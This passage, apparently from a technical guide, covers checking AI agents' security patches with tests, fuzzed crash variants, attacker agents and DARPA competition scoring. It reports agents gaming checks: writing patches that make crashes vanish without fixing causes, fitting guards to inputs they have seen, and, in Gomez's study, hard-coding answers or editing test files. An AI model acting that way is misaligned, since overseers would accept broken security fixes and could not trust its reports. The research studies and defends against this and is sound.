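Results are similar for harder vulnerabilities. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a study by the company's research group, Off-by-1 Labs. The group chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities whose full fixes needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. The six included a privilege escalation in Linux, a use-after-free in Chrome and a remote code execution in the mail server Exim. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, from prompts that described the bug with varying accuracy. The group excluded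 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without changing other behaviour or adding a security problem. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed behaviour they should have left alone, for example by altering how the program parsed expressions or rejecting valid inputs. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. So about 44% of the patches that fully fixed the vulnerability also changed other behaviour.

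Carefully checked guidance raised the share of clean fixes only slightly, to 31%, and wrong guidance about the cause or the fix lowered it to 15%. More than a third of the complete fixes were fragile, meaning that they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. 1Password reports on its research page that 17% of patches fixed the flaw robustly.

These rates don't predict results for ordinary fuzzing bugs, which usually need smaller fixes. The results also varied widely between the six vulnerabilities, and 1Password acknowledges feedback that its default tool settings and cost limits may have held the models back. 1Password doesn't say how many of the behaviour-changing patches would have failed the projects' own tests, but it has published all the patches, so another team could run the tests on them.

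### When a correct fix fails the test

Each kind of functionality test can also reject a correct fix. A developer's test can do so when there are several valid fixes and the agent chooses a different one from the maintainers. Suppose the maintainers of the length-byte program cut long titles to 64 bytes and add a test that expects the first 64 bytes of a 90-byte title. A patch that returns −1 for long titles is just as safe, and a careful reviewer might prefer it, but it fails the test. A test that compares the exact wording of an error message can also reject a correct patch.

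Gatti Pinheiro's benchmark gives a rough idea of how often tests reject valid fixes. After publishing the results, Gatti Pinheiro found and corrected five hidden security tests that rejected valid alternative fixes. The corrections raised each model's solve rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four of its 60 runs. Across the five models, that is 10 to 20 of the 124 runs that the corrected tests accept. If all 124 fixes are valid, the original tests rejected between 8% and 16% of them. A model wrote these security tests, and all 20 bugs were in Python, so the rate for maintainers' own tests may differ.

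Existing tests can reject a correct fix when they encode the faulty behaviour. ContraFix classifies ten of its agent's 59 failures on 225 of Wei and colleagues' vulnerabilities as patches that did the same as the maintainers' fix but failed older tests. Those tests required the old behaviour, such as silently accepting malformed input. The agent's patches for the other 166 vulnerabilities passed. If all of those were correct, the old tests rejected 10 of 176 correct patches, or about 6%. If some were wrong, the rate was higher. The count of ten may be too high, though, because the researchers were judging their own agent's patches.

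For memory errors, a loop can find many such tests in advance by running the old suite once on the vulnerable program with the sanitizer on. Suppose an old test parses a 70-byte title and expects `parse_title` to return 0. In an ordinary build, the six extra bytes may land somewhere harmless, so the test passes. After the correct fix, the program refuses the record and the test fails. The sanitizer run exposes the overflow, and the team can then correct the test before any agent starts work. This doesn't help with malformed input that the program accepts without a memory error. In those cases, a maintainer has to decide whether the old test still describes what the program should do.

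A broken test environment also causes false rejections. In another 16 ContraFix failures, the patch matched the maintainers' fix, which itself failed because of proxy problems or mismatched Docker images. Running the suite on the unpatched program first would show many of these failures, and the loop should ignore any test that already fails there.

Flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, are harder to spot with a single run. If each of 1,000 tests fails at random once in 10,000 runs, a loop that rejects a patch for any failure will reject about 10% of correct patches. Rerunning only the failed tests, and rejecting the patch if one fails again, would nearly eliminate these rejections if the failures were independent. But they often aren't, because an overloaded machine can make the same test time out repeatedly. The loop should therefore rerun a failed test on both the patched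 and unpatched programs, under the same conditions, and count it against the patch only if the unpatched program keeps passing.

Rerunning failed tests can hide race conditions. A patch that introduces a new race may fail a test once in 20 runs, so it will usually pass if a single failure is allowed. For patches that change locking or the order in which threads free memory, the loop should run the relevant tests many times and compare how often they fail before and after the patch.

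## Testing with crashing inputs the agent has not seen

Functionality tests and output comparisons cannot catch the early return for n ≥ 90 or the guard in `parse_title`, because both patches go wrong only on invalid records. Catching them requires testing with variants of the crashing input that the agent has not seen.

Which patches still crash depends on the variant chosen. The table shows the results for the reproducer and three variants, each with as much text as its length byte requires.

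| Patch | Title, n = 90 (the reproducer) | Title, n = 200 | Title, n = 65 | Author, n = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early return if n is 90 or more | No crash | No crash | Crash | Crash |
| Copy deleted | No crash | No crash | No crash | No crash |
| Guard in `parse_title` only | No crash | No crash | No crash | Crash |
| Correct fix | No crash | No crash | No crash | No crash |

The smallest length that overflows is 65, so a record of that length gets past any guard set too high. An author record with n = 65 also exposes the misplaced guard, so this single input catches both patches. Choosing it requires knowing that the limit is 64 and that authors share the code with titles. Both facts may be unavailable when a loop repairs a new bug, so the loop needs many input variants.

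Variant inputs cannot catch a patch that deletes the `memcpy`, because replaying them only detects crashes and nothing can overflow once the copy is gone. They therefore add to functionality tests but cannot replace them.

### Making variants

The simplest method is to change the reproducer slightly and keep the versions that still crash the vulnerable program. If the loop changes only the length byte, the 25 values from 65 to 89 all cause new crashes and expose the special-case patch. A randomly chosen overflowing length exposes it only about 13% of the time.

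A fuzzer automates this and can also change the structure of the file. Shen and colleagues run two fuzzers on the vulnerable build for ten minutes each, as in earlier work such as Meta's AutoPatchBench. The first, a directed fuzzer called ConcFuzz, makes inputs that follow the reproducer's path through the program up to some branch and then diverge, so they cluster around the bug. The second is the fuzzer that OSS-Fuzz already uses for the project, which explores more widely. ConcFuzz found a median of 33 new variants per vulnerability, and the OSS-Fuzz fuzzer found four. If the variants for the length-byte bug had random overflowing lengths, four of them would catch the special-case patch about 43% of the time and 33 would catch it 99% of the time.

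A single reproducer makes a poor starting point for an ordinary fuzzer, which may stop as soon as the input crashes or behave as if it had no starting input. Shen and colleagues first expand the reproducer into at most ten inputs by mutating it against the repaired program. They then start the main run from those inputs, with the fuzzer set to continue after each crash. A team with a new bug has no repaired program, but it can mutate the reproducer with a short script instead.

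Another option is to fuzz the patched build for whatever the patch left open, but this must be repeated for every patch. Zhang and colleagues report that two of the seven finalists in DARPA's competition, Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish, briefly fuzzed their patched projects to look for incomplete repairs. Producing variants from the vulnerable build takes only one fuzzing run per bug, and the loop can do this before the agent starts work.

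Byte-level mutation works badly on structured input. The mruby bug (CVE-2022-1276) needs a call with exactly 13 ordinary arguments, and random changes to a line of Ruby rarely produce another valid call with 13. Someone who reads the code can quickly write the matching call on an array. Pooling the inputs of several independent finders and asking a second agent to attack the patch can also produce variants that draw on an understanding of the code.

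### PatchBench

The fullest measurement of what variants catch is PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026. It has 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, covering 16 classes of weakness. They built it from the ARVO collection as follows:

1. For each bug, they identified the functions that the maintainers' fix changed. They recorded the chain of function calls when the reproducer first reached one of those functions, and again at the crash.
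2. They kept a bug only if the fixed functions were absent from the crash trace and the two chains had at most half of their functions in common. An agent therefore can't find the place to repair just by reading the sanitizer report.
3. They moved each bug into the newest version of the project that could still accept it, then rewrote the surrounding code without changing its behaviour.
4. They wrote a reference fix by hand, starting from the maintainers' patch.
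5. They dropped any bug without a working fuzzer or a test suite that compiles.

The third step stops agents from reproducing fixes they saw in training. On SEC-Bench, an older benchmark, about 25% of agents' patches closely resembled the maintainers' own. On PatchBench, the share was at most 1.4% for each of the three agents tested.

The researchers replay every fuzzed input on both the vulnerable program and the program with the reference fix. Inputs that crash only the vulnerable program become variants, and inputs that crash neither become benign inputs, which test whether a patch preserves behaviour. Many benign inputs from the directed fuzzer follow most of the reproducer's path, so they run the code that a patch is likely to change.

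A patch solves a task if it passes both of these checks:

- **Security.** Neither the reproducer nor any variant triggers a sanitizer error.
- **Behaviour.** No benign input triggers a sanitizer error, the program's output on each benign input matches the reference, and the patched program passes every unit test that the reference passes.

To compare outputs, Shen and colleagues modified the fuzzing harnesses to record results such as decoded values and generated files. They ran the reference three times and discarded any input whose output varied.

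The evaluation covered 11 agents and cost about $6,500 in total. Each agent received the source code, the sanitizer report, the reproducer and commands to rebuild and replay. Web search was off, and the budget was $5 per task, except for Atlantis, Team Atlanta's competition system, which runs on four machines and had $5 for each. The figures below are percentages of the 213 tasks.

| Agent | Stopped the reproducer | Stopped the reproducer and all variants | Passed the behaviour checks | Solved |
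|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| Buttercup | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
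| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 48.8 | 60.6 | 31.5 |
| RoboDuck | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

The top three agents stopped the reproducer on more than 97% of tasks. Their rates fell to between 75% and 82% with the variants added, and to between 57% and 59% with the behaviour checks as well. Averaged over all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the reproducer, 65.9% also stopped the variants, and 45.3% passed the behaviour checks too and so solved the task. The factor of 1.83 is the ratio of the first average to the last. About a fifth of the patches that stopped the reproducer failed on the variants, and about 31% of the remaining patches failed the behaviour checks.

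The variants and the behaviour checks mostly caught different patches. Codex stopped the reproducer on 207 tasks but solved 126, so a repair loop that checked only the reproducer would have wrongly accepted 81 patches. Of these, 33 failed at least one variant, and the other 48 passed every variant but failed the behaviour checks. By the figures in the table, at least 19 of the 33 passed all the behaviour checks, so a loop that ran those checks but not the variants would have accepted them.

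Replaying only the reproducer also gives a misleading ranking of the agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 came fourth by that measure but eighth by tasks solved, behind OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stopped far fewer reproducers. Increasing Codex's budget from $5 to $15 per task raised its score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and larger budgets didn't help. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved.

Codex added a local check near the reported crash in 41 of its 81 patches. In one task from RDKit, a chemistry library, it resized an array just before the line that overflowed it. That array could no longer overflow, but other inputs carried the same malformed values into different arrays further on in the code. A variant catches this kind of patch because it takes one of these other routes. In assimp, a library for 3D models, Claude Code rewrote a loop in a way that removed the overflow but changed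 the number of faces in the resulting 3D model. Variants can't catch this fault because the overflow is gone.

These rates probably overstate the problem for an ordinary stream of fuzzing bugs. Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose fix lies away from the crash, but in Mei and colleagues' data on ARVO, only 46% of fixes are outside the trace. For the rest, a guard near the crash is more often correct. But PatchBench also accepts some wrong patches. When the researchers reviewed accepted patches by hand, they found that about 7% of those from Codex and from Atlantis left the cause partly unrepaired, in ways that none of the generated inputs exposed.

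### Pooling inputs from several finders

In the semifinal of DARPA's competition, a team's patch had to stop the crashing input that the same team had submitted. Zhang and colleagues note that this disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at finding bugs. For the final, DARPA dropped the requirement that a team submit a crashing input with its patch, but the patch had to stop every crash that any team or the organisers had found for that vulnerability.

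DARPA's guide works through an example with four teams, A to D, and inputs by the challenge authors:

| Vulnerability | Inputs that a patch must stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | One each from teams A and D, two from team B, one from the authors |
| 2 | One from team A, one from the authors |
| 3 | One from team D, one from the authors |
| 4 | One from team C |

Team A knows one of the five inputs for vulnerability 1. If its patch stops that input but fails on any of the others, the patch does not count as a repair. Teams tend to reach the same bug in different ways, so a patch that fits only one team's input is likely to fail on another's. The organisers scored patches only after the deadline, so a team could not use the results to adjust its patch.

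The rule's strength depends on the pool of inputs. In the example, a patch for vulnerability 4 is tested against only one input, and if team C wrote the patch, that input is also team C's. The scoring gave teams little reason to enlarge the pool. Submitting a second input for the same vulnerability did not change a team's score, and Zhang and colleagues found that all seven teams filtered out duplicates before submitting, so the organisers probably received fewer variants than the teams had found. The pool could also be very uneven. After a server crash, the Lacrosse team's system produced little except more than 1,200 inputs for one vulnerability.

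Most teams imitated the rule inside their own systems. They used one or a few inputs while an agent was editing, to keep each cycle short, and replayed a larger set before submitting. Trail of Bits used several inputs throughout, and Lacrosse used only one. A company can do the same with little effort if its fuzzers run continuously, since they usually hit the same bug many times before anyone fixes it. It can keep those duplicate crashes, which most teams throw away, and test patches against them.

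### A second agent that attacks the patch

P2Patch, the system by Iranmanesh and colleagues, generates new attacks in response to each patch. It starts from a written description of the vulnerability and its location, without the vulnerability's public identifier or the official fix. Then it proceeds in rounds:

1. The exploiting agent writes an input that demonstrates the vulnerability. It has three attempts, and the run ends if none of them works.
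2. The patching agent edits the program until the input no longer works, with at most two corrections.
3. The exploiting agent attacks the patched program and looks for a different way to trigger the same vulnerability.
4. If it succeeds, the patching agent must stop both the new attack and the original one. The loop then returns to step 3, for up to four rounds.
5. At the end, the controlling program replays every attack found so far and runs the project's regression checks. If an old attack works again, it rejects the patch.

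The controlling program runs each attack to check whether it works, so it doesn't rely on either agent's claim of success. The researchers tested the system on 101 published vulnerabilities, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++. Many of the Java ones let an attacker write files or inject commands without causing a crash, so "attack" is more accurate here than "crashing input".

With Claude Haiku 4.5 as both agents, the exploiting agent broke an accepted patch in 41 of the 101 runs and found 68 such bypasses in total. The rate did not fall with later rounds. It was 41% in the first, 37% in the second, 53% in the third and 50% in the fourth, which only eight runs reached. The system rejects an attack that merely repeats an earlier command but does not check whether a new attack differs in substance, so Iranmanesh and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit.

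To find out whether the extra rounds produced better patches, the researchers wrote a separate set of attacks by hand and kept it hidden from both agents. The set contains 324 attacks that the official fixes stop and 66 that still work after the official fix. The figures are the average share of attacks that the final patch stopped, with a run counted as zero if it produced no accepted patch.

| Configuration | Attacks the official fix stops | Attacks the official fix misses |
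|---|---|---|
| One pass from the description, no attack to test against | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| One attack, patch until it fails | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Full loop with up to four rounds of new attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The middle row is closest to an ordinary repair loop, and its advantage over a single pass was too small to distinguish from chance. Adding the attacker raised the score for 10 of the 101 vulnerabilities in the first column and 7 of the 40 in the second, and lowered it for none. The gain in the first column was modest, mainly because most patches already stopped everything in that set. The largest gain in the second column came from the first round of attacks.

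Seeing a first attack can also narrow the agent's repair. On CVE-2018-17297, a flaw in unpacking archives, the single-pass agent repaired several paths, while the agent that had seen a working attack repaired only the path that attack used. The attacker then found no bypass that would have prompted a wider repair.

The full loop cost $2.09 per vulnerability on average, against $0.45 for the single pass. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the loop cost $0.54 and scored 82.1% and 60.8%. With GLM 5.2, it cost $2.43 and scored 92.1% and 79.5%. No one has compared an attacking agent with a fuzzer on the same patches, so it is unclear when the extra cost is justified. A fuzzer with only a memory sanitizer would miss flaws that don't crash the program, so the agent is the obvious choice for those.

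### Keeping variants hidden

A variant is no longer a reliable test once the agent can read it, because the agent can write a patch that handles only the inputs it has seen. Suppose the loop's only variant for the length-byte bug is a title with n = 70, and the agent finds it. Changing the guard to `n >= 70` would make the patch pass both the reproducer and the variant, but lengths 65 to 69 would still overflow.

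Telling the agent only that it failed also leaks information. The agent can lower the threshold in its guard one step at a time and resubmit until the loop accepts the patch, which again happens at 70. The leak from each verdict is small, but it adds up to a lot if the loop allows dozens of attempts.

Feeding failures back to the agent is still useful because a failing variant contains information about the bug. From a sanitizer report that names `parse_author`, the agent can learn that a second caller exists, and it may then move the guard into the helper. Fuzzing Brain's system feeds failures back by adding compiler errors, failed diffs and fuzzer output to the conversation before the model tries again, according to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025). The P2Patch results suggest that such feedback generalises to some extent, since patches that had faced more attacks also stopped more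 of the hidden ones.

Splitting the variants into two sets gives both benefits. The loop shows the agent its failures on one set and adds those inputs to the visible tests. It keeps the other set for the final decision and shows the agent no results from it. Iranmanesh and colleagues similarly separate the attacks that drive the repair from those that score it. Near-identical inputs should go in the same set. If n = 70 is in the visible set and n = 71 is in the hidden one, a patch that adds the guard `n >= 70` will pass both, so the hidden input adds nothing.

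### When a variant triggers another bug

A crash when an input is replayed on the patched program is not always evidence against the patch, because the input may have triggered a different bug. Suppose a fuzzer produces a file with a 200-byte title followed by a date record, and the date parser has an unrelated crashing bug. On the vulnerable build, the sanitizer stops the program at the title, so the input looks like a valid variant. With the correct fix, the program rejects the title, moves on to the date, and crashes there. A loop that counts any crash as a failure would reject the correct fix, and the agent would then use its remaining attempts on the wrong problem.

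Avoiding this requires grouping crashes by cause, and the usual methods are unreliable. The 2018 survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* lists three in practical use: comparing the chain of function calls at the crash, comparing which code the input ran, and tracing the bad data backwards from the crash. The first is the most common. A tool computes a short code, called a stack hash, from the innermost few calls, often three to five, and counts crashes with the same hash as one bug.

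In the length-byte program, the three innermost calls for a long title are `memcpy`, `copy_field` and `parse_title`. For a long author they are `memcpy`, `copy_field` and `parse_author`. A hash of three calls therefore treats them as two bugs, and a hash of two treats them as one. The two errors have opposite effects on a repair loop:

- **Splitting one bug into two** removes good variants. The author record goes into another group, and the patch with its guard in `parse_title` passes.
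- **Merging two bugs into one** adds bad variants. Suppose a third function, `parse_tag`, passes `copy_field` a buffer of only 32 bytes. A tag with n = 40 crashes in the same two innermost calls, but the correct fix for titles and authors still allows it, so the loop rejects that fix.

Grouping crashes by their symptoms often counts one bug as several or several bugs as one. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) compared stack hashes with the true causes of crashes in cxxfilt, a small tool for decoding C++ names. Hashing would have overstated the number of bugs by two orders of magnitude, although one bug's 568 inputs all correctly received the same hash. *FirmReBugger* (2026), which covers software for small devices, describes an interrupt that arrived at a different moment and changed the call chain for the same bug. It also describes two separate overflows that corrupted the same variable,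 so their crashes looked alike.

More careful methods take more computing. The method Igor, for example, has a recommended running time of 15 minutes per crashing input in its first phase alone. *GPTrace* (2025) estimates that this phase would have taken nearly 4,000 processor hours on its test data. GPTrace itself uses a language model to compare call chains and sanitizer reports, which a fuzzer can record while it runs.

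Another approach groups crashes by the patch that stops them. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min et al., 2026) describes the patching half of Team Atlanta's competition system. When a crash arrives, the system replays it on its existing patches and treats it as a duplicate if one of them stops it. In the competition, this reduced 99 crashing inputs for the organisers' planted bugs to 27 patches.

This saves a lot of work, but it relies on the patches being right. If the stored patch for the length-byte bug is the early return for n ≥ 90, a title with n = 65 still crashes, so the system files it as a new bug and asks for another patch. That mistake is fairly harmless because the new patch may stop both inputs, in which case Kim and colleagues merge the two. A patch that is too broad does more damage. One that rejects every file stops every crash, so all the program's bugs would look like one. The researchers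 also warn that merging can produce a "superman patch", a complicated change meant to fix several problems at once.

DARPA combined grouping by crash with grouping by the organisers' own patches. Those patches came from the people who had planted most of the bugs, so the organisers could trust them more than an agent's.

### Screening variants against a reference fix

Benchmarks can remove most stray inputs by replaying each candidate on the reference fix and discarding any that still crash it, as Shen and colleagues do. In the example above, the date record would still crash the reference fix, so the benchmark would discard it.

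One weakness of screening is that it can keep an input that a correct patch fails. Suppose the reference fix abandons the file at the long title, while an agent's equally sound fix skips that record and reads on. The reference never reaches the date, so the input passes screening, but the agent's patch does reach the date and crashes. Shen and colleagues don't report how many correct patches their variants rejected, and no one else seems to have measured this for any set of variants.

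Screening crashing inputs against the official fix can also discard those most likely to expose an incomplete patch, because the official fix may itself be incomplete. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes an agent that writes crashing inputs for ARVO bugs. Some of these inputs also crash the officially repaired version, which means that either the fix was incomplete or the agent had found something else. Iranmanesh and colleagues found attacks that still work after the official fix for 40 of their 101 vulnerabilities, and maintainers later closed 14 of those gaps. Shen and colleagues check every reference fix by hand for this reason. In one case from Skia, a graphics library, the recorded fix only changed how the fuzzer's input was decoded, so the old reproducer no longer reached the bug.

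A newly found bug has no reference, so the loop needs other safeguards. It can shrink each variant until removing anything more stops the crash, which would strip the date record from the example file. When a variant crashes the patched program, the loop can compare the new sanitizer report with that variant's report from before the patch. The same kind of error in the same function is good evidence that the bug is still there. A crash somewhere else could be a second bug or, as with RDKit, the same bad data causing a failure later in the program. The loop should send those cases to a reviewer instead of rejecting the patch.

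Le and colleagues replay each reproducer ten times, and variants for bugs that depend on timing need the same number of replays. If a bug appears in one run out of five, a single replay misses it 80% of the time, while ten replays miss it about 11%.

### Fuzzing time

Generating variants as Shen and colleagues do takes 20 minutes of fuzzing per bug, or about 71 machine-hours for all 213 tasks. Each bug needs fuzzing only once, however many patches are tested, and the fuzzer can run while the agent reads the code. Replaying a few dozen inputs on an existing build usually takes seconds, although harnesses for large projects can be slow to start. A team with only ten minutes per bug should use them for directed fuzzing, since that stage produced about eight times as many variants as the other.

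Fuzzing each patched build takes much more computing time, because an agent may submit many patches. A sensible compromise is to fuzz only patches that have passed every other check. Finding no crash in ten minutes is weak evidence that none exists, especially if the program needs structured input. Any crash that fuzzing finds needs the same care over its cause, and there is no report from the vulnerable build to compare it with unless the loop also replays the new input on that build. If the input crashes only the patched build, the patch has either introduced a fault or let the program reach one that the original crash had kept it from reaching.

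## Handling a patch that fails a check

Suppose a check flags 30 of the 40 wrong patches and 6 of the 60 correct ones in the first section's example of 100 patches. The harm from the six false rejections depends on what the loop does with the 36 flagged patches.

| Response | What becomes of a correct fix that the check wrongly flags | What the agent learns about the check |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the patch | The project loses it, unless another correct patch for the same bug passes | Nothing |
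| Retry in the same session, with the failure shown | The agent changes or abandons it, perhaps for a worse patch that passes | What failed and, after several tries, roughly where the limit lies |
| Restart from a clean session | A new session may write the same fix and meet the same rejection | Nothing, unless the loop copies the failure into the new prompt |
| Pass it to a person with the flag attached | It survives if the reviewer recognises it | Nothing, but the team finds out whether the check was right |

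Nobody seems to have compared all four on the same set of patches, so the evidence comes from separate studies.

### Discarding the patch

Discarding a failed patch does the least harm when the loop has several candidates for each bug. It can even increase the number of correct fixes, because removing a wrong patch from the top of a ranked list can move a correct one up. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that, across ten repair tools, the top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases without a filter, 185 with the PRISM filter and 127 with the PATCH-SIM filter. These figures come from PRISM's own evaluation.

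*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues at Google, 2025) tests a filter that makes two language-model calls. The first uses the bug report and the unpatched source code to describe what a correct fix should do, and the second judges the patch against that description. The filter can also keep only the patches with the highest confidence scores. On 174 bugs reported by people, 14% of unfiltered patches passed a hidden test, compared with 16%, 21% and 29% of the patches that survived three increasingly strict settings. The share of bugs fixed per attempt fell by 2, 4 and 7 percentage points, respectively. The agent fixed only 11% of the bugs per attempt without the filter, so the strictest setting probably discarded more than half of its fixes.

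They also tried the filter on 50 bugs found by sanitizers, using patches that had already stopped the reproducer. A reviewer who read one patch per bug would find an acceptable one 50% of the time without the filter and 62% of the time with its strictest setting. Reading four unfiltered patches per bug raised the chance to 74%. The 62% excludes bugs for which the filter discarded every patch. This happened to the only null-pointer bug in the set, although the agent had written at least one acceptable patch for it.

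### Retrying in the same session

Most repair loops show the agent the failure and let it try again. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge fed failed patches back to the model, and five had a model reflect on what went wrong. This works well for compiler errors, which describe real faults, but when a check wrongly rejects a correct patch, the message steers the agent away from it.

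The old test expects `parse_title` to accept a 70-byte title, so the correct guard, `n > 64`, fails it. If the loop runs its tests without the sanitizer, the agent can raise the guard to `n > 70`, which passes the test and still stops the reproducer but lets titles of 65 to 70 bytes overflow.

Meta's patch generator for AutoPatchBench sent build and crash errors back to the model for up to five steps, then started a new session. Sometimes the model changed or removed code so that the crash went away but the cause remained. Meta saw this more often when the generator asked for another try within the same session, but published no counts. The shared session may explain only part of the difference, because later attempts are also on harder bugs, where an honest fix is less likely in any session. In coding experiments by Zhong and colleagues, agents also cheated slightly more when they had several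 submissions with feedback.

Retries produce more patches that pass, meaning only that the program builds and the reproducer no longer crashes it. Llama 4 Maverick produced 73 such patches, 44 of them on the first attempt, and the total was still rising at the tenth. Few of these patches were correct. The agent also learns more about the check with each retry, so a loop should keep the results on its hidden variants out of the agent's session.

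### Letting the agent report a faulty check

Meta suggested letting the model say "I cannot fix it", but warned that this might lower the success rate. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested a related idea on general coding problems by giving agents a tool to report suspected faults in the tests to an independent authority.

Her nine tasks were competitive-programming problems with faulty checkers, which reject some valid solutions or rely on wrong test data. An agent could solve the problem properly and still fail, like a repair agent whose correct fix is wrongly rejected. She ran eight models five times on each problem, for 360 runs per condition. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hard-coded an answer or edited the test files.

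| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither the tool nor a policy | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| A written policy against hard-coding and test edits | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

On nine similar problems with sound checkers, agents with neither the tool nor the policy hardly ever cheated, so the faulty checks seem to have prompted most of the cheating. With both measures in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating. Google's two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases, 15 of which involved edits to test files. A loop can block those edits by judging the patch in a clean copy.

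The two measures did not hurt agents' honest work. They solved 50.6% of the tasks with neither measure and 52.5% with both, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the cost per run was about the same. Gomez measured the solve rates with separately written validators because the original checkers were unreliable. The agents filed 154 reports, and 153 named the actual defect.

These results are weaker evidence of how agents would use the tool when a check is sound. Every task on which agents had the tool contained a real defect, so the experiment could not show how often an agent facing a hard bug would blame a good test instead. The prompt also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, which may account for some of the tool's effect. The experiment also excluded six models that rarely cheated. A repair team could try the tool with little effort, but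 should have someone confirm each report before changing a check.

### Restarting from a clean session

A restart removes the failed patch and its error messages from the model's context and gives the agent another independent chance, but repeated restarts eventually stop helping. Kim and colleagues ran each of Team Atlanta's five in-house agents five times on 92 vulnerabilities from the competition, and most agents had stopped finding new patches by the fifth run. Each agent produced passing patches for 72 to 84 of the vulnerabilities, and together they covered 87, so switching to a different agent can help where repeating the same one does not.

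Restarting until a patch passes does not help if the check rejects every correct fix for a bug, as it will when an old test requires the faulty behaviour. It can also lead to accepting a wrong patch. Suppose 40% of sessions on such a bug write a wrong patch, and the check passes a quarter of those. Each session then has a 10% chance of producing a patch that passes, and any patch that passes is wrong. The chance of accepting a wrong patch is 41% within five sessions and 65% within ten.

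The loop should cap the number of restarts and compare the rejected patches. If several clean sessions write nearly the same patch and one check rejects them all, the check may be at fault. Cambronero and colleagues describe a Google deployment that made similar use of agreement between patches. For null-pointer bugs, the system generated up to five patches and chose one for a person to review by majority vote, ignoring differences in naming.

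### The accuracy penalty in the AI Cyber Challenge

Systems in DARPA's competition had to decide for themselves whether to submit a doubtful patch. Inaccurate submissions reduced their score through a multiplier, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of accurate submissions.

The fourth power makes early mistakes cheap and repeated ones expensive. Consider a system that finds one vulnerability and patches it at once, earning 2 points for the crashing input and 6 for the patch. Leaving aside the bonus for linking the two, it has 8 points from two accurate submissions:

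| Inaccurate submissions | r | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.988 | 7.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.938 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.802 | 6.42 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.590 | 4.72 |

This system would lose 0.10 points for a wrong patch to another vulnerability and gain up to 6 for a right one, so submitting a doubtful patch is worthwhile even at a 2% chance of success. The scoring formula mainly deters large numbers of guesses, which was one of its stated purposes.

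Five of the seven teams lost at most 1.1 points to the penalty, while the security company Theori lost 16.3 and Fuzzing Brain lost 13.5. Zhang and colleagues report that only 31.7% of Theori's patches and 23.3% of Fuzzing Brain's were accurate, and attribute the low rates mostly to bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges. Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, but would have finished second without the penalties.

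A patch lowered r if it broke a file rule, failed to build or stopped no known vulnerability. Failing the functionality tests did not lower r, partly because, as DARPA noted, a system might have no way to run them itself. DARPA gave no reason for penalising breaches of the file rules, but a system can easily avoid them by checking its diff against the published rules before submitting.

The same distinction suits a company's loop, which can let the agent retry without penalty after failures it could not have predicted and count other failures against it. Functionality tests also sometimes reject correct fixes, so exempting them kept teams from being penalized a second time for a false rejection. But a system can then resubmit until it passes tests it cannot see.

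### Ranking and holding back doubtful patches

The finalists also reduced their risk by choosing which patches to submit and when. During development, Kim and colleagues noticed that some agents quickly wrote patches that removed functions or returned early, which pass when a project has few functionality tests. Those agents would have supplied most of the patches if Team Atlanta had started all its agents together and taken the first passing patch. It therefore ran its more reliable agents first and moved to the next only when one failed. In later tests, the agent that ran first produced 91% of the successful patches.

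This did not solve the problem when tests were missing. The system submitted 42 patches in the final. Of these, 28 were for vulnerabilities the organisers had planted, and only one was wrong. The other 14 were for unplanned vulnerabilities, which had no functionality tests designed for them, and ten were wrong. One of those ten caught the exception thrown by a JSON parser and returned null, without fixing the parser's bug. A loop could reasonably send a patch to a reviewer whenever no test runs the code it changes.

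Other teams delayed their patches, according to Zhang and colleagues. Shellphish kept all its candidates for at least an hour, then submitted them in order of how many crashing inputs each one stopped. Three teams also wrote patches for suspected bugs that they had not managed to trigger, and delayed submitting those:

- Theori waited at least 45 minutes, and submitted them only if its patches for reproduced bugs had been succeeding.
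- Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed.
- Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

Waiting gives a fuzzer time to find an input that can test the patch, but a patch's value fell steadily from 6 points to 3 over the challenge. Fuzzing Brain's delayed patches could therefore earn at most 4.5. A company that waits in the same way leaves the bug open longer.

### Passing the patch to a person

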